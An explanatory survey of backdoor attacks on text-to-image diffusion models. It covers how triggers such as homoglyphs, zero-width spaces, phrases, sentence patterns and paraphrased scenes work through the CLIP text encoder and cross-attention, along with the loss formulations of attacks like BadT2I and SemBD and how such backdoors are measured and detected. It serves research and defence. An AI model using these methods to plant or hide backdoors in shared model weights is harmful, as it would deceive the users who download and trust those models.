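# Backdoors triggered by prompt words in text-to-image models: the text encoder and cross-attention

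## How a prompt steers an image model, and where a backdoor can sit

A backdoor in a text-to-image model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into the model's weights and that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a character, a word, a phrase or sometimes a meaning. The target is what the attacker wants the triggered image to show, which can be a whole scene, an object, a style or an attribute. For clean prompts, which don't contain the trigger, the model still produces much the same images as before.

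*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) presented the first attack of this kind on a text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into vectors. In its running example, replacing a Latin o with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter in a prompt for boats on a lake makes the model generate an image of the singer Rick Astley. The attack changes the text encoder and leaves the image generator as it was. The text encoder is part of the conditioning pathway, which also includes the tokenizer that cuts the prompt into pieces and the layers through which the image generator takes in the encoder's output.

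Following one prompt, "a photo of a cat", through Stable Diffusion v1.5 helps show why a change there is enough. The model dates from 2022 and is several generations old, but its weights are public, and much of the research on these backdoors used it or the nearly identical v1.4.

### From five words to 77 vectors

Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder and tokenizer from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. According to the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the tokenizer puts the text in lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 49,152. "A photo of a cat" becomes five tokens, with a start marker added before them and an end marker after them. The encoder takes a fixed length of 77 positions, so more end markers fill the rest,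 as *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The cat prompt therefore becomes one start marker, five words and 71 end markers.

The encoder looks up a vector for each token and passes all 77 through a twelve-layer transformer, which mixes information between positions. The output is the prompt's embedding, a list of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. CLIP uses only the vector at the end marker when it compares a text with an image, but Stable Diffusion passes the whole list to the image generator, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*.

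The mixing runs in one direction. In each attention layer of the encoder, every position receives a weighted average over positions, and CLIP adds a mask M to the scores before it turns them into weights:

softmax((QKᵀ + M)/√d)V, where M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so position i attends only to itself and earlier positions. In "a photo of a cat", the vector for "cat" depends on the words before it, but the vector for "photo" would be the same if the prompt ended in "dog". *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP has no second mask to exclude the padding. The 71 end markers come after everything else, so information from the whole prompt collects in them.

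This gives a trigger wide reach. Even at "cat", the last word, a trigger can change its own vector and the 71 after it, or 72 of the 77. Only the vectors for the start marker and the four words before the trigger stay unchanged. Struppek and colleagues noticed that traces of the original prompt sometimes survive in a triggered image, particularly when the trigger is in keywords added to the prompt. They do not explain why, but the mask is a plausible reason.

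The padding vectors affect the picture, but the word vectors affect it more when both are present. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, used 400 prompts that each named two animals. When they blanked out the vectors of all the words and left only the start marker, end marker and padding, only 4% of the images showed neither animal, against 1.5% with the embedding intact. Zhang and colleagues got a similar image from a single end marker. But when Chen and colleagues blanked out only the part of the prompt with the second animal, 89% of the images showed the first animal alone, although the padding still held information about both. Yu and colleagues likewise found that blanking word vectors changes the image far more than blanking an equal number of padding vectors. A trigger that altered only the padding vectors would therefore probably be outweighed by the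 word vectors.

### Where the image takes in the words

The image side starts from random noise. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder expands at the end. Each side is compressed by a factor of 8, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. A network called the U-Net estimates the noise in this grid, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, uses 30 such steps.

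The text encoder runs once, and the same 77 vectors serve at every step. The usual pipeline also makes a second noise estimate from an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two:

estimate = empty + s × (prompted − empty)

The notebook sets s to 7.5. Whatever the embedding contributes gets this multiplication, a trigger's contribution included.

The words reach the grid through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists the resolutions at which they work, from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8. Each layer computes

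softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with K = W_k c and V = W_v c

Here c is the prompt's embedding. Q holds one query vector for each position in the image, computed from the half-finished picture, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. W_k and W_v are fixed matrices, the key and value projections, that turn each token's vector into a key and a value. For each image position p, the layer takes the dot product of the query at p with each of the 77 keys, divides by √d, and applies a softmax to get 77 positive weights that add up to one. It then adds up the 77 values, each multiplied by its weight, and puts the sum back into the picture at p.

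The keys, matched against the queries, determine how much weight each part of the image gives to each token, and the values determine what that part receives. Suppose a patch in the middle of the grid gives 60% of its weight to "cat". Then 60% of what it receives is the value of "cat", and if someone has made that value equal to the value of "zebra", that share is zebra's value instead. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a similar division, in which keys and queries control placement while values control shape and appearance. In *ConceptSplit*, Lim, Won and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for it. When they taught models new subjects from a few photographs, changing the keys made the maps of which token went where noisy, while changing only the values left the maps focused. The division is a rule of thumb, since keys also affect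 whether a token gets any significant weight.

Padding also receives some of the attention in SDXL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) measured 77 to 80% of the attention on the prompt's own tokens and the rest on end markers and padding.

After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass, without receiving the prompt. The text affects the image only through the keys and values, and the projections that compute them are small compared with the U-Net. A copy of the model's README on Hugging Face gives about 123 million parameters for the text encoder and 860 million for the U-Net. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts the key and value projections at 19.2 million, or 2.2% of the U-Net. The U-Net has sixteen cross-attention layers, of which five are 320 channels wide, five are 640 and six are 1,280,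 for a total of 12,480 channels. Each channel needs 768 weights for its keys and 768 for its values, which gives 19,169,280 weights.

Attackers have used this route by retraining the text encoder, editing one of its layers, or recomputing W_k and W_v with a formula. None of these methods requires teaching the U-Net to generate anything new. Its developers trained it against a fixed CLIP encoder, so it already produces a zebra when it receives the vectors for "zebra", and the attacker only has to make the trigger yield those vectors, or keys and values like theirs. Wang and colleagues' attack relies on their finding that similar projections give similar images. A backdoor therefore fails if its target is something the generator cannot produce, as Struppek and colleagues note.

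### Backdoors, adversarial prompts and the usual attacker

Wang and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a formula, in which f is the clean model, f* is the altered one, and y is the rest of the prompt. The attacker wants f*(y with the trigger) to be as close as possible to f(y with the target). If the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the target is "zebra", the altered model should produce for "a photo of a beautiful cat" what the clean model produces for "a photo of a zebra". The attacker also needs f* to behave like f on clean prompts, because otherwise users would soon notice that the model was broken.

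An adversarial prompt can look much like a backdoor trigger, because both use an odd string of characters to produce an unexpected picture, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The person who writes the prompt searches for text that exploits the existing weights. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for example, adds adversarial tokens to prompts for an ordinary Stable Diffusion model. Struppek and colleagues took their idea from earlier findings that a single non-Latin character can bias the images of an unaltered model, so a strange result from a Cyrillic letter does not prove that there is a backdoor. The test is to run the same prompt, with the same starting noise, through the original weights and compare the images.

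Most of this research assumes the same sort of attacker. Training an image model from scratch is expensive, so people download one from a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. The attacker downloads a model, changes some of its weights and republishes it, and the user loads it believing it is the original or a harmless variant. Struppek and colleagues assume the attacker has the clean text encoder and a modest collection of English text, but knows nothing about the system that will use the encoder. They add that most applications use the encoder without further training that might disturb the backdoor. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the weights but no data.

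These assumptions are plausible for v1.5. The company Runway published the model and later took its page down, according to *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archival re-upload on Hugging Face, so anyone who downloads the model from Hugging Face today has to trust someone else's copy. One mirror's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* states that the mirror is not affiliated with Runway.

The weak spot in the threat model is how the trigger gets into the prompt. If it is an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful cat", users will eventually type it themselves. But nobody types a Cyrillic о into an English sentence by accident, so Struppek and colleagues have to assume a second malicious component, such as a prompt-improvement tool that inserts the character.

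### Four measures and their blind spots

Attack success rate is the share of images from triggered prompts that show the target. Wang and colleagues generate 1,000 images from "a photo of a" plus the trigger and use an image classifier to count the zebras. The rate depends on the classifier, and the target has to be a category the classifier knows, which is one reason zebras are so common in this literature. A style or a change of mood is hard to score as a yes or a no. A rate of 100% on one short prompt also does not show how the backdoor behaves in a long prompt, or with half of the trigger. Struppek and colleagues thought the measure a poor fit for image generation, where success is a matter of degree, and relied mainly on similarities between embeddings.

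FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, addresses image quality on clean prompts. An image-recognition network converts a set of real photographs and a set of generated images into feature vectors, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. The formula does not include the prompt, so a model that produced good dogs for cat prompts and good cats for dog prompts would score no worse. Damage to a few words also has little effect on the score, because even if every cat came out wrong, only a small minority of the 10,000 captions in a typical test would be affected. Struppek and colleagues saw FID improve as they added more whole-scene backdoors to one encoder, while their measure of the backdoors' strength fell. Scores from different papers are not comparable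 either. Struppek and colleagues' clean v1.4 scored 17.05 and Wang and colleagues' clean v1.5 scored 16.16, a gap several times the 0.13 that Wang and colleagues report between their clean and backdoored models.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for a text and its vector for an image, usually multiplied by 100. It indicates whether images from clean prompts still match what the user asked for. It can also indicate whether images from triggered prompts match the backdoor's target, provided the text used for scoring describes that target. *EvilEdit*'s printed formula uses the triggered prompt, but its clean model scores only 9.98, which is far too low for pictures of cats compared with the words "beautiful cat", so the score must have been computed with text describing the zebra target instead. Chen and colleagues object that CLIP similarity cannot establish whether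 a named object is in the picture. The scoring also has to use a clean copy of CLIP, since otherwise the backdoored encoder would be used to evaluate its own effect on the images.

LPIPS also uses a neural network's features, and it measures how different two images look, with zero for identical images. Researchers give the clean and altered models the same clean prompt and the same starting noise, then compare the two results. This is a stricter test than FID because it compares individual pairs of images. But a difference between two images doesn't necessarily mean the altered model is worse. Yu and colleagues show that small changes in the text can rearrange a whole image, and a slight shift in the embedding may do the same. The altered model may draw an equally good cat that faces the other way, and LPIPS would count that against it. A low value shows only that the images are similar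 for the prompts tested.

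## What can serve as a trigger: characters, words, phrases and meanings

The choice of trigger determines how much control the attacker has over when the backdoor activates. If the trigger is a character that users don't normally type, the backdoor activates only when the attacker or a malicious prompt tool adds that character to the prompt. If it is a common word, any user can activate the backdoor by accident, and a user who asks for a cat and gets a zebra may become suspicious.

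### Look-alike and invisible characters

The Unicode standard gives every character a number, and letters from different scripts get different numbers even when they look the same. For example, the Latin o (U+006F), the Cyrillic о (U+043E) and the Greek ο (U+03BF) look alike in most fonts. Such characters are called homoglyphs.

CLIP's tokenizer works on the bytes in which a computer stores text, and these differ as well. The Latin o takes one byte (6F in hexadecimal), while the Cyrillic о takes two (D0 and BE), as does the Greek ο (CE and BF). The tokenizer builds tokens by merging runs of bytes that often occurred together in its training text, so a common word such as "boat" can become a single token. If the word contains a Cyrillic о instead, the bytes no longer match and the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, at least one of which contains the foreign letter. Converting the text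 to lower case doesn't undo this, since a capital Cyrillic О becomes a small Cyrillic о. The attacker gets a token that almost never appears in English prompts, inside a word that looks normal.

The choice of foreign letter makes almost no difference. When Struppek and colleagues repeated their attack with Greek, Korean and Armenian letters in place of the Cyrillic one, the embeddings of triggered prompts came just as close to the target's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 each time. They list seventeen possible substitutes for o, and a careful reader would notice some of them, such as ô. *BlackMirror* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoors, gives the example "a phôto of a dog" and describes the change as not visible, although the circumflex can be seen.

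A trigger can also be an invisible character. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used the zero-width space (U+200B) because readers can't see it and it has no meaning that could disturb the rest of the prompt, but the text encoder still registers it. Their attack, BadT2I, retrains the U-Net and not the text encoder, though the trigger still reaches the U-Net through the encoder.

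Emoji can serve as unusual trigger tokens, but they are not disguised. Struppek and colleagues put five whole-scene backdoors into one encoder and activated each by adding a different emoji to the end of the prompt. Because people type emoji, a user could activate such a backdoor by accident.

That is much less likely with a Cyrillic о, but only in English, because people who write prompts in Russian type the letter all the time. Struppek and colleagues trained their encoders to behave normally on English text. Nothing in that training would stop the backdoor from firing on Russian prompts, so it might well do so, though they did not test this.

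An attacker targeting English speakers can get the character into a prompt through a malicious prompt tool. Struppek and colleagues also mention spreading prompts over the internet, which can work because copying and pasting preserves the unusual character. Both routes put fewer people at risk, because the attacker has to reach the same person twice, once with the model and once with the prompt. The tool does let the attacker limit the attack to one user or one day, because the backdoor stays inactive until the tool inserts the character.

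An attacker can also type the trigger themselves. Zhai and colleagues mention using an innocent-looking prompt to get explicit images past a filter. The victim is then whoever runs the service, and other users may never come across the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues also mention a legitimate use, where a model's owner adds a harmless backdoor as a watermark and later types the trigger into a suspected copy to check where it came from.

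### Rare strings and ordinary words

A meaningless string such as "cf" is about as rare in normal prompts as a misplaced Cyrillic letter, but Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, reject it as a trigger because human readers and automatic defences can easily spot it. They prefer a homoglyph or a common word or phrase, such as "McDonald" or "teddy bear".

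When the trigger is a common word, users type it without knowing it is a trigger. To test measures of bias, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) built models in which "burger" produced images of McDonald's, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola. The paper treats it as essential that triggers be natural words people would use anyway. A user who asks for a picture of two friends having coffee has already typed the trigger, so no malicious prompt tool is needed to insert it.

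A common trigger word affects more people than a rare one, and the harm is different. An attacker can use a homoglyph to produce a shocking image at a chosen moment, whereas a backdoor on "coffee" works more like a hidden advertisement, slightly changing a great many pictures. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of the second kind, designed to affect ordinary users. The image still matches the prompt, so a user who compares the two finds nothing wrong, but the model changes features that the prompt left open and makes the chosen bias four to eight times as common.

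If an everyday word triggered a drastic change in the image, users would soon notice. In Wang and colleagues' attack, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, so the first few people to ask for a beautiful cat will see that something is wrong. An attacker who wanted an ordinary word to keep working as a trigger would probably choose a target that users could mistake for an ordinary tendency of the model.

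### Phrases that fire on their parts

A phrase gives the attacker a trigger that is rarer than its individual words but needs no odd characters. For example, "beautiful" and "cat" are both common, but people use them together less often than either alone. *BlackMirror* gives ten test prompts for a backdoor that turns a "cute dog" into a cat, including "A sleepy cute dog lies on a cozy blanket". If the backdoor responds only to the full phrase, the same prompt without "cute" should still produce a dog.

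The false trigger rate is the share of prompts containing only part of the trigger that still activate the backdoor. When the rate is high, users who never typed the full phrase get the wrong picture. This also makes the backdoor easier to discover, because someone will investigate a model that gets every dog wrong.

Zhai and colleagues tried "I love diffusion" as a trigger, which CLIP's tokenizer splits into four common tokens: "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". The backdoor was meant to add a small picture to the corner of the image. After ordinary backdoor training, the picture also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the trigger's words. This is to be expected, since nothing in the training taught the model to treat part of the phrase differently from the whole.

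Zhai and colleagues addressed false triggers by changing the examples on which the altered model has to match the clean one. Half of the time they added only some of the trigger's words to the front of a normal caption, and the other half they put the whole trigger somewhere other than the front. After this training, the patch appeared only when the full trigger, "I love diffusion", opened the prompt. They support this with sample images but give no false trigger rate, so it is unclear how often the fix fails. Wang and colleagues also protect selected words from their edit to prevent false triggers.

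Even when the trigger must match exactly, the backdoor can work with other words that were not in the training captions. In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues used the zero-width space as a trigger to turn dogs into cats. Their training captions contained "dog" or "dogs" but never "puppy", yet when they asked for a puppy with the trigger present, they got a kitten. The model had learned something about dogs as a subject, not just to substitute one word for another. This raises the possibility of a trigger that has no fixed wording.

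### The shape of a sentence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, used a grammatical pattern as the trigger, so the words can vary as long as the pattern stays the same. They parsed DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users, counted how often each sentence structure occurred, and picked a rare one: determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. Their example of a prompt that activates the backdoor is "His dog in the yard barked at the man", and one of their targets is the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight.

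To teach the text encoder the pattern, they had GPT-4o write 1,100 sentences with this structure, using 900 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They made the clean examples by swapping, adding or deleting words in the same sentences, so the encoder saw nearly identical vocabulary with and without the trigger and could distinguish the two only by structure. In their examples, changing a few words of a triggered prompt in this way brings back the normal picture. The match can't be completely strict, though, since "the man" has a determiner that the printed pattern lacks.

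Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 97.5% for their attack, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues got 66.2% when they later used it as a baseline for their own. They also found much more damage to images from clean prompts, with FID rising from 24.49 for the unaltered model to 48.70, while Zhang and colleagues had measured a rise from 19.08 to 20.82. The later tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead of v1.4, and researchers don't always get the best results from a rival's method, so these factors may explain part of the difference. Still, the gap is large enough to leave some doubt about how reliably an encoder can learn a purely grammatical trigger.

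Zhang and colleagues chose this sentence pattern because users rarely type it. They note that real prompts consist largely of nouns, with few verbs. Like a homoglyph, the trigger would therefore mostly come from the attacker or from a tool that rewrites prompts, but nothing in the sentence would look odd.

### A meaning as the trigger

In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a scene made up of a subject, an action, an object and a setting. In the main example, a cat chases a butterfly in a yard. The prompt can describe this scene in any words, so "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" and "Outside in the yard, a cat pursued a butterfly" both activate the backdoor. One of the targets is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

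The method, which they call SemBD, leaves the text encoder alone and changes the key and value projections in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Chen and colleagues write eleven paraphrases of the scene and run them through the encoder. They then adjust the projections over 800 training steps so that each paraphrase gives the keys and values that the target prompt gives in the clean model. In simplified form, they minimise

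Σᵢ ‖W\*cᵢ − W c_target‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖W\*rⱼ − W rⱼ‖²

where W is the original projection and W\* the altered one, cᵢ is the embedding of paraphrase i, and rⱼ is the embedding of a fragment of a paraphrase. The left-hand sum implants the backdoor. The right-hand sum is the regularisation, which pushes the altered model to treat fragments such as "the cat in the yard" exactly as the clean model does. The number λ sets how much the fragments count.

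For the test, GPT-5 generated 100 more descriptions of the scene, none of which were used in training. All of them activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion v1.5. On SDXL, the success rate averaged 99.8% over six runs with different random seeds. Four other pairs of trigger and target gave similar results, so the attack's success was not specific to the cat and the butterfly.

Chen and colleagues explain the generalisation with a bound. If the embeddings of two prompts differ by at most ε, then their keys differ by at most ε‖W_k‖ and their values by at most ε‖W_v‖, where ‖W‖ measures the size of the matrix. Prompts with nearly the same embedding therefore have nearly the same effect. The algebra is sound, but it is doubtful that paraphrases have such close embeddings. The bound compares embeddings position by position, and turning an active sentence into a passive one moves the cat from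 near the beginning to near the end. The CLIP similarity between the new test prompts and the trigger prompts also went as low as 0.65. The results on unseen paraphrases are therefore better evidence of generalisation than the bound is.

The method's main weakness follows from the same reasoning. If prompts close to the trigger have the same effect, some that are close but incomplete will also activate the backdoor. Without regularisation, the false trigger rate for these prompts was 77.78% on SD v1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL. With regularisation (λ = 0.5), it fell to 3.04% and 5.72%, while the success rate stayed at 100% on both models.

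Those low rates come from fragments of the same kind that the regularisation had used, so they show mainly that the model learned what it had practised. A harder test used newly written prompts, 100 of each type, that left out or changed part of the scene:

| What the prompt lacks or changes | False trigger rate, SD v1.5 | False trigger rate, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No cat | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | 14.5% | 13.4% |
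| No butterfly | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| A similar scene, such as a dog chasing the butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the four types with one part missing, the rate is 10.6% on SD v1.5 and 20.3% on SDXL, more than three times the rate for the fragments. The 37.8% on SDXL is worse than it looks, because the prompts that Chen and colleagues label as lacking only the subject can lack more. One of their examples, "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off", has no cat and therefore no chase, so half of the scene is missing.

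Part of the reason may be that SDXL embeds complete and incomplete scenes closer together than v1.5 does. On SDXL, prompts without a cat had an average CLIP similarity of 0.91 to the trigger prompts, against 0.94 for complete descriptions. On v1.5, the averages were 0.66 and 0.81. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because SDXL prompts without a chase were even more similar, at 0.93, and activated the backdoor much less often. Simply increasing λ doesn't help either. At λ = 0.9, SDXL's success rate dropped to 72.6% and its false trigger rate on fragments rose to 10.3%. v1.5 did better, with 95.9% success and 0.3% false triggers at λ = 1.

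A user can activate a trigger of this kind by asking for a picture of the scene, without an attacker adding anything to the prompt. How often this happens depends on the scene. Few people will ask for a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, but Chen and colleagues also tested the trigger of a man on the street holding an umbrella, which is an ordinary request.

Users who get a strange picture usually reword the prompt and try again, but this also fails against SemBD. The new prompt means the same as the old one, so it produces the astronaut again. With other triggers, retyping the prompt by hand removes a homoglyph or a zero-width space, and rephrasing it breaks up a trigger phrase or sentence pattern.

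### Odd characters in models that nobody has altered

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) tested homoglyphs on the ordinary versions of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, which inspired *Rickrolling the Artist*. When they replaced the A of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek capital alpha, DALL-E 2 produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. With the Scandinavian Å, it produced small colourful houses by the water.

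Researchers measured the effect on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by inserting single characters between the words of short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, and generating 100 images for each combination. They then used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check the images for features of the culture associated with each character. A Greek ο raised the share of building pictures with Greek features from 6.9% to 54.5%, and a Korean character raised the share of Korean-looking people from 0.8% to 67.7%. The Cyrillic о, the standard trigger in *Rickrolling the Artist*, had the weakest effect of the five characters tested, raising the share from 0% to 10.5% for buildings and from 0.5% to 1.3% for people.

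The cause lies in CLIP's text encoder, which puts characters from the same script close together in its embedding space. Struppek and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of a Latin and a Korean letter and added it to the embedding of a plain English prompt. The pictures shifted in the same way as with the Korean letter itself. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on about a hundred languages, showed no significant association between scripts and cultures. The original CLIP probably makes this association because it learned mostly from English captions, in which the occasional Korean letter tended to come with a picture of something Korean.

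This behaviour came from the training data and is in the weights that the developers released. It is not a backdoor, because no attacker put it there. Some users may want it as a quick way to move the pictures away from the models' Western defaults. A malicious prompt tool could exploit it to produce stereotyped images of people, but that would be an adversarial prompt.

Comparing the model with the original weights settles most cases, since a natural bias appears in both. Without a trusted original, the tester has to examine the effect itself. A natural bias reflects the culture associated with the script, so a Greek letter that produces images of Rick Astley is suspicious. Other letters from the same script should also have a similar effect if the bias is natural, because CLIP groups them together, whereas a backdoor triggered by the Cyrillic о need not respond to the Cyrillic а. Natural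 biases also tend to weaken in longer prompts or when they are overridden by strong details such as a celebrity's name.

For backdoors that replace the whole scene, there is also a measurement. Such a backdoor sends every triggered prompt to the same place, so prompts that have nothing in common end up with nearly the same embedding. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues capture this with a score:

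z = (mean similarity between triggered prompts − mean similarity between clean prompts) / variance of the similarities between clean prompts

With the Cyrillic о, the clean encoder scored 0.39 and the backdoored encoders about 102. The score divides by the variance, whereas an ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation, so 102 does not mean 102 standard deviations, but the difference is still very large. The natural bias changes some pictures but hardly makes unrelated prompts more alike.

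The score doesn't work for backdoors that only add an attribute, because the prompts then keep their separate subjects. The hardest backdoor to detect would be one that imitated the natural bias, for instance by making a Greek letter add Greek columns to every building. The columns would match the culture associated with the script, and the rest of the picture would stay the same, so a tester without the original weights would have little evidence of a backdoor except that the effect seemed too strong.

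## What the trigger changes: the whole scene, an object, a style or an attribute

A trigger can replace everything the user asked for, or change one detail and leave the rest of the picture as the prompt describes it. The scope of the change affects how soon a user notices the backdoor and which metric can measure whether it works.

### How much of the prompt survives

The most complete change a trigger can make is to replace the whole scene with a fixed image. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. The attack trains a model to output one particular picture of a cat whenever the prompt contains the trigger "latte coffee", regardless of the rest of the prompt and the starting noise. Because only one output is correct, the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and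 those of the target, is enough to judge the result.

Whole-prompt replacement, as in the Rick Astley example, also discards what the user wrote, but the new scene looks different each time, so comparing pixels can't show whether the attack worked. Struppek and colleagues instead measured the CLIP similarity between the images and the text of the target prompt. The clean model averaged 0.303 when given the target prompts directly, and a fully successful backdoor should reach roughly the same score.

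Object substitution changes one object in the scene. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, adding the trigger to the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" produces a cat in the umbrella. An image classifier can count how many generated images show a cat, as it does with zebras for EvilEdit.

An added style or attribute doesn't contradict the prompt. The 35 target attributes that Struppek and colleagues used include "black and white photo", "wearing a hat" and "with a mustache". To check for a style, researchers have to train a classifier for it or ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about the image. This kind of question also works for an added object, as when Lin and colleagues made "dog" produce a dog and a zebra. The target can also be a patch, a small fixed picture in one corner, and here MSE works again if it is computed only over that corner.

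None of these measures shows whether the rest of the prompt survived. Lin and colleagues added a preservation rate for this purpose. GPT-4o lists everything in the prompt except the part the backdoor targets, turns each item into a yes-or-no question about the image, and reports the share of yes answers. If the target is a black-and-white photo and the prompt asks for three dogs on a beach, the questions are whether the image contains a dog, three dogs and a beach. GPT-4o judged both columns here:

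| Attack | Target | Target appears | Rest of the prompt survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues, whole prompt | Cat instead of dog | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (EvilEdit) | Cat instead of dog | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues (BadT2I) | Cat instead of dog | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Struppek and colleagues, attribute | Black-and-white photo | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| Zhai and colleagues (BadT2I) | Black-and-white photo | 91.3% | 90.7% |
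| Zhai and colleagues (BadT2I) | Patch in the corner | 99.6% | 89.7% |

The whole-prompt attack turns a dog into a cat most often, but it also removes the umbrella. EvilEdit and BadT2I succeed less often but preserve most of the scene. Their preservation rates are close to those of the same models on clean prompts, where 83 to 86% of the answers were yes. The attribute attack preserves less, probably because it replaces the whole word containing the trigger character with the attribute.

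The results also depend on the judge. With an ordinary image classifier instead of GPT-4o, the share of BadT2I's images judged to show a cat fell from 40.3% to 24.8%. The classifier gives each image a single label, so it may well label a cat on a sofa "sofa". It recognised the dog in only about half of the images from clean dog prompts. The whole-prompt attack's rate barely fell, to 95.4%, presumably because a picture of a cat and little else is easy to label.

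### BadT2I: retraining the image generator

BadT2I retrains the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Zhai and colleagues argue that attacks on the text encoder can alter the images only to a limited extent. This is convincing for the corner patch, since the clean U-Net has never learned to put that particular picture in a corner, but less so for objects and styles, where BadT2I itself relies on what the U-Net had learned before the attack.

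For the patch, they pasted a picture of 128 by 128 pixels into the upper left of ordinary photographs and added the trigger, a zero-width space, to the captions. The pictures were a landscape, a letter M and a smiling face. Training then went on as it normally does for a diffusion model: the program adds noise to an image, and the U-Net has to estimate that noise with the help of the caption. A second term in the loss preserves clean behaviour. Leaving out the time step, the loss is

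λ‖ε_θ(z_patch, c_trigger) − ε‖² + (1 − λ)‖ε_θ(z, c) − ε̂(z, c)‖²

z_patch and z are the noisy versions of a patched and an ordinary image, c_trigger and c are the embeddings of captions with and without the trigger, and ε is the true noise. ε_θ is the U-Net being trained, and ε̂ is a frozen copy of the clean U-Net. The left-hand term trains the U-Net to produce the patch, and the right-hand term penalises it for departing from the clean model on clean captions. Zhai and colleagues set λ to 0.5. When they dropped the right-hand term and just mixed patched images into the training data, FID was worse and the patch was less accurate.

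The object backdoor alters captions but no images. For a photograph captioned "a cat on a sofa", the frozen copy estimates the noise from that caption, and the U-Net in training learns to match the estimate when given the trigger and "a dog on a sofa". The training data were 250 cat pictures, plus 250 dog pictures with their true captions to preserve clean behaviour. For the style backdoor, the U-Net in training gets the plain caption with the trigger and learns to match the frozen copy's estimate for the same caption with "black and white photo" added.

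*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that attacks based on mismatched images and captions are often easy to detect. This is a serious problem for an attacker who has to add the pairs to someone else's dataset unnoticed. But in the scenarios that Zhai and colleagues consider, the attacker trains the model, either as a hired contractor or before publishing it, and the victim may only ever see the weights.

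After 2,000 training steps, which took less than two hours on four A100 GPUs, the patch appeared in 88.5 to 98.8% of triggered images, depending on the picture used as the patch. The other targets needed 8,000 steps and worked less often. Dogs became cats in 65.8% of images and motorbikes became bicycles in 73.0%, while the three styles Zhai and colleagues tried appeared in 60.1 to 75.7%. FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, against 12.97 for the clean model. A single model with one backdoor of each type, each with its own trigger, did about as well.

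The 65.8% for cats is far above the 40.3% that Lin and colleagues measured. Part of the gap may come from the classifier, which Zhai and colleagues trained only to tell cats from dogs, so a malformed animal that is neither can still count as a cat. Lin and colleagues also used v1.5 instead of v1.4.

The two groups explain the differences between targets differently. Zhai and colleagues think diffusion models learn pixels faster than meanings. Lin and colleagues suggest that a target is easier when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. A backdoor that is supposed to draw a cat, for example, conflicts with a prompt that still contains the word "dog". Their own figures fit this explanation, with 91.3% for the style and 40.3% for the object, but in the original figures styles did no better than objects.

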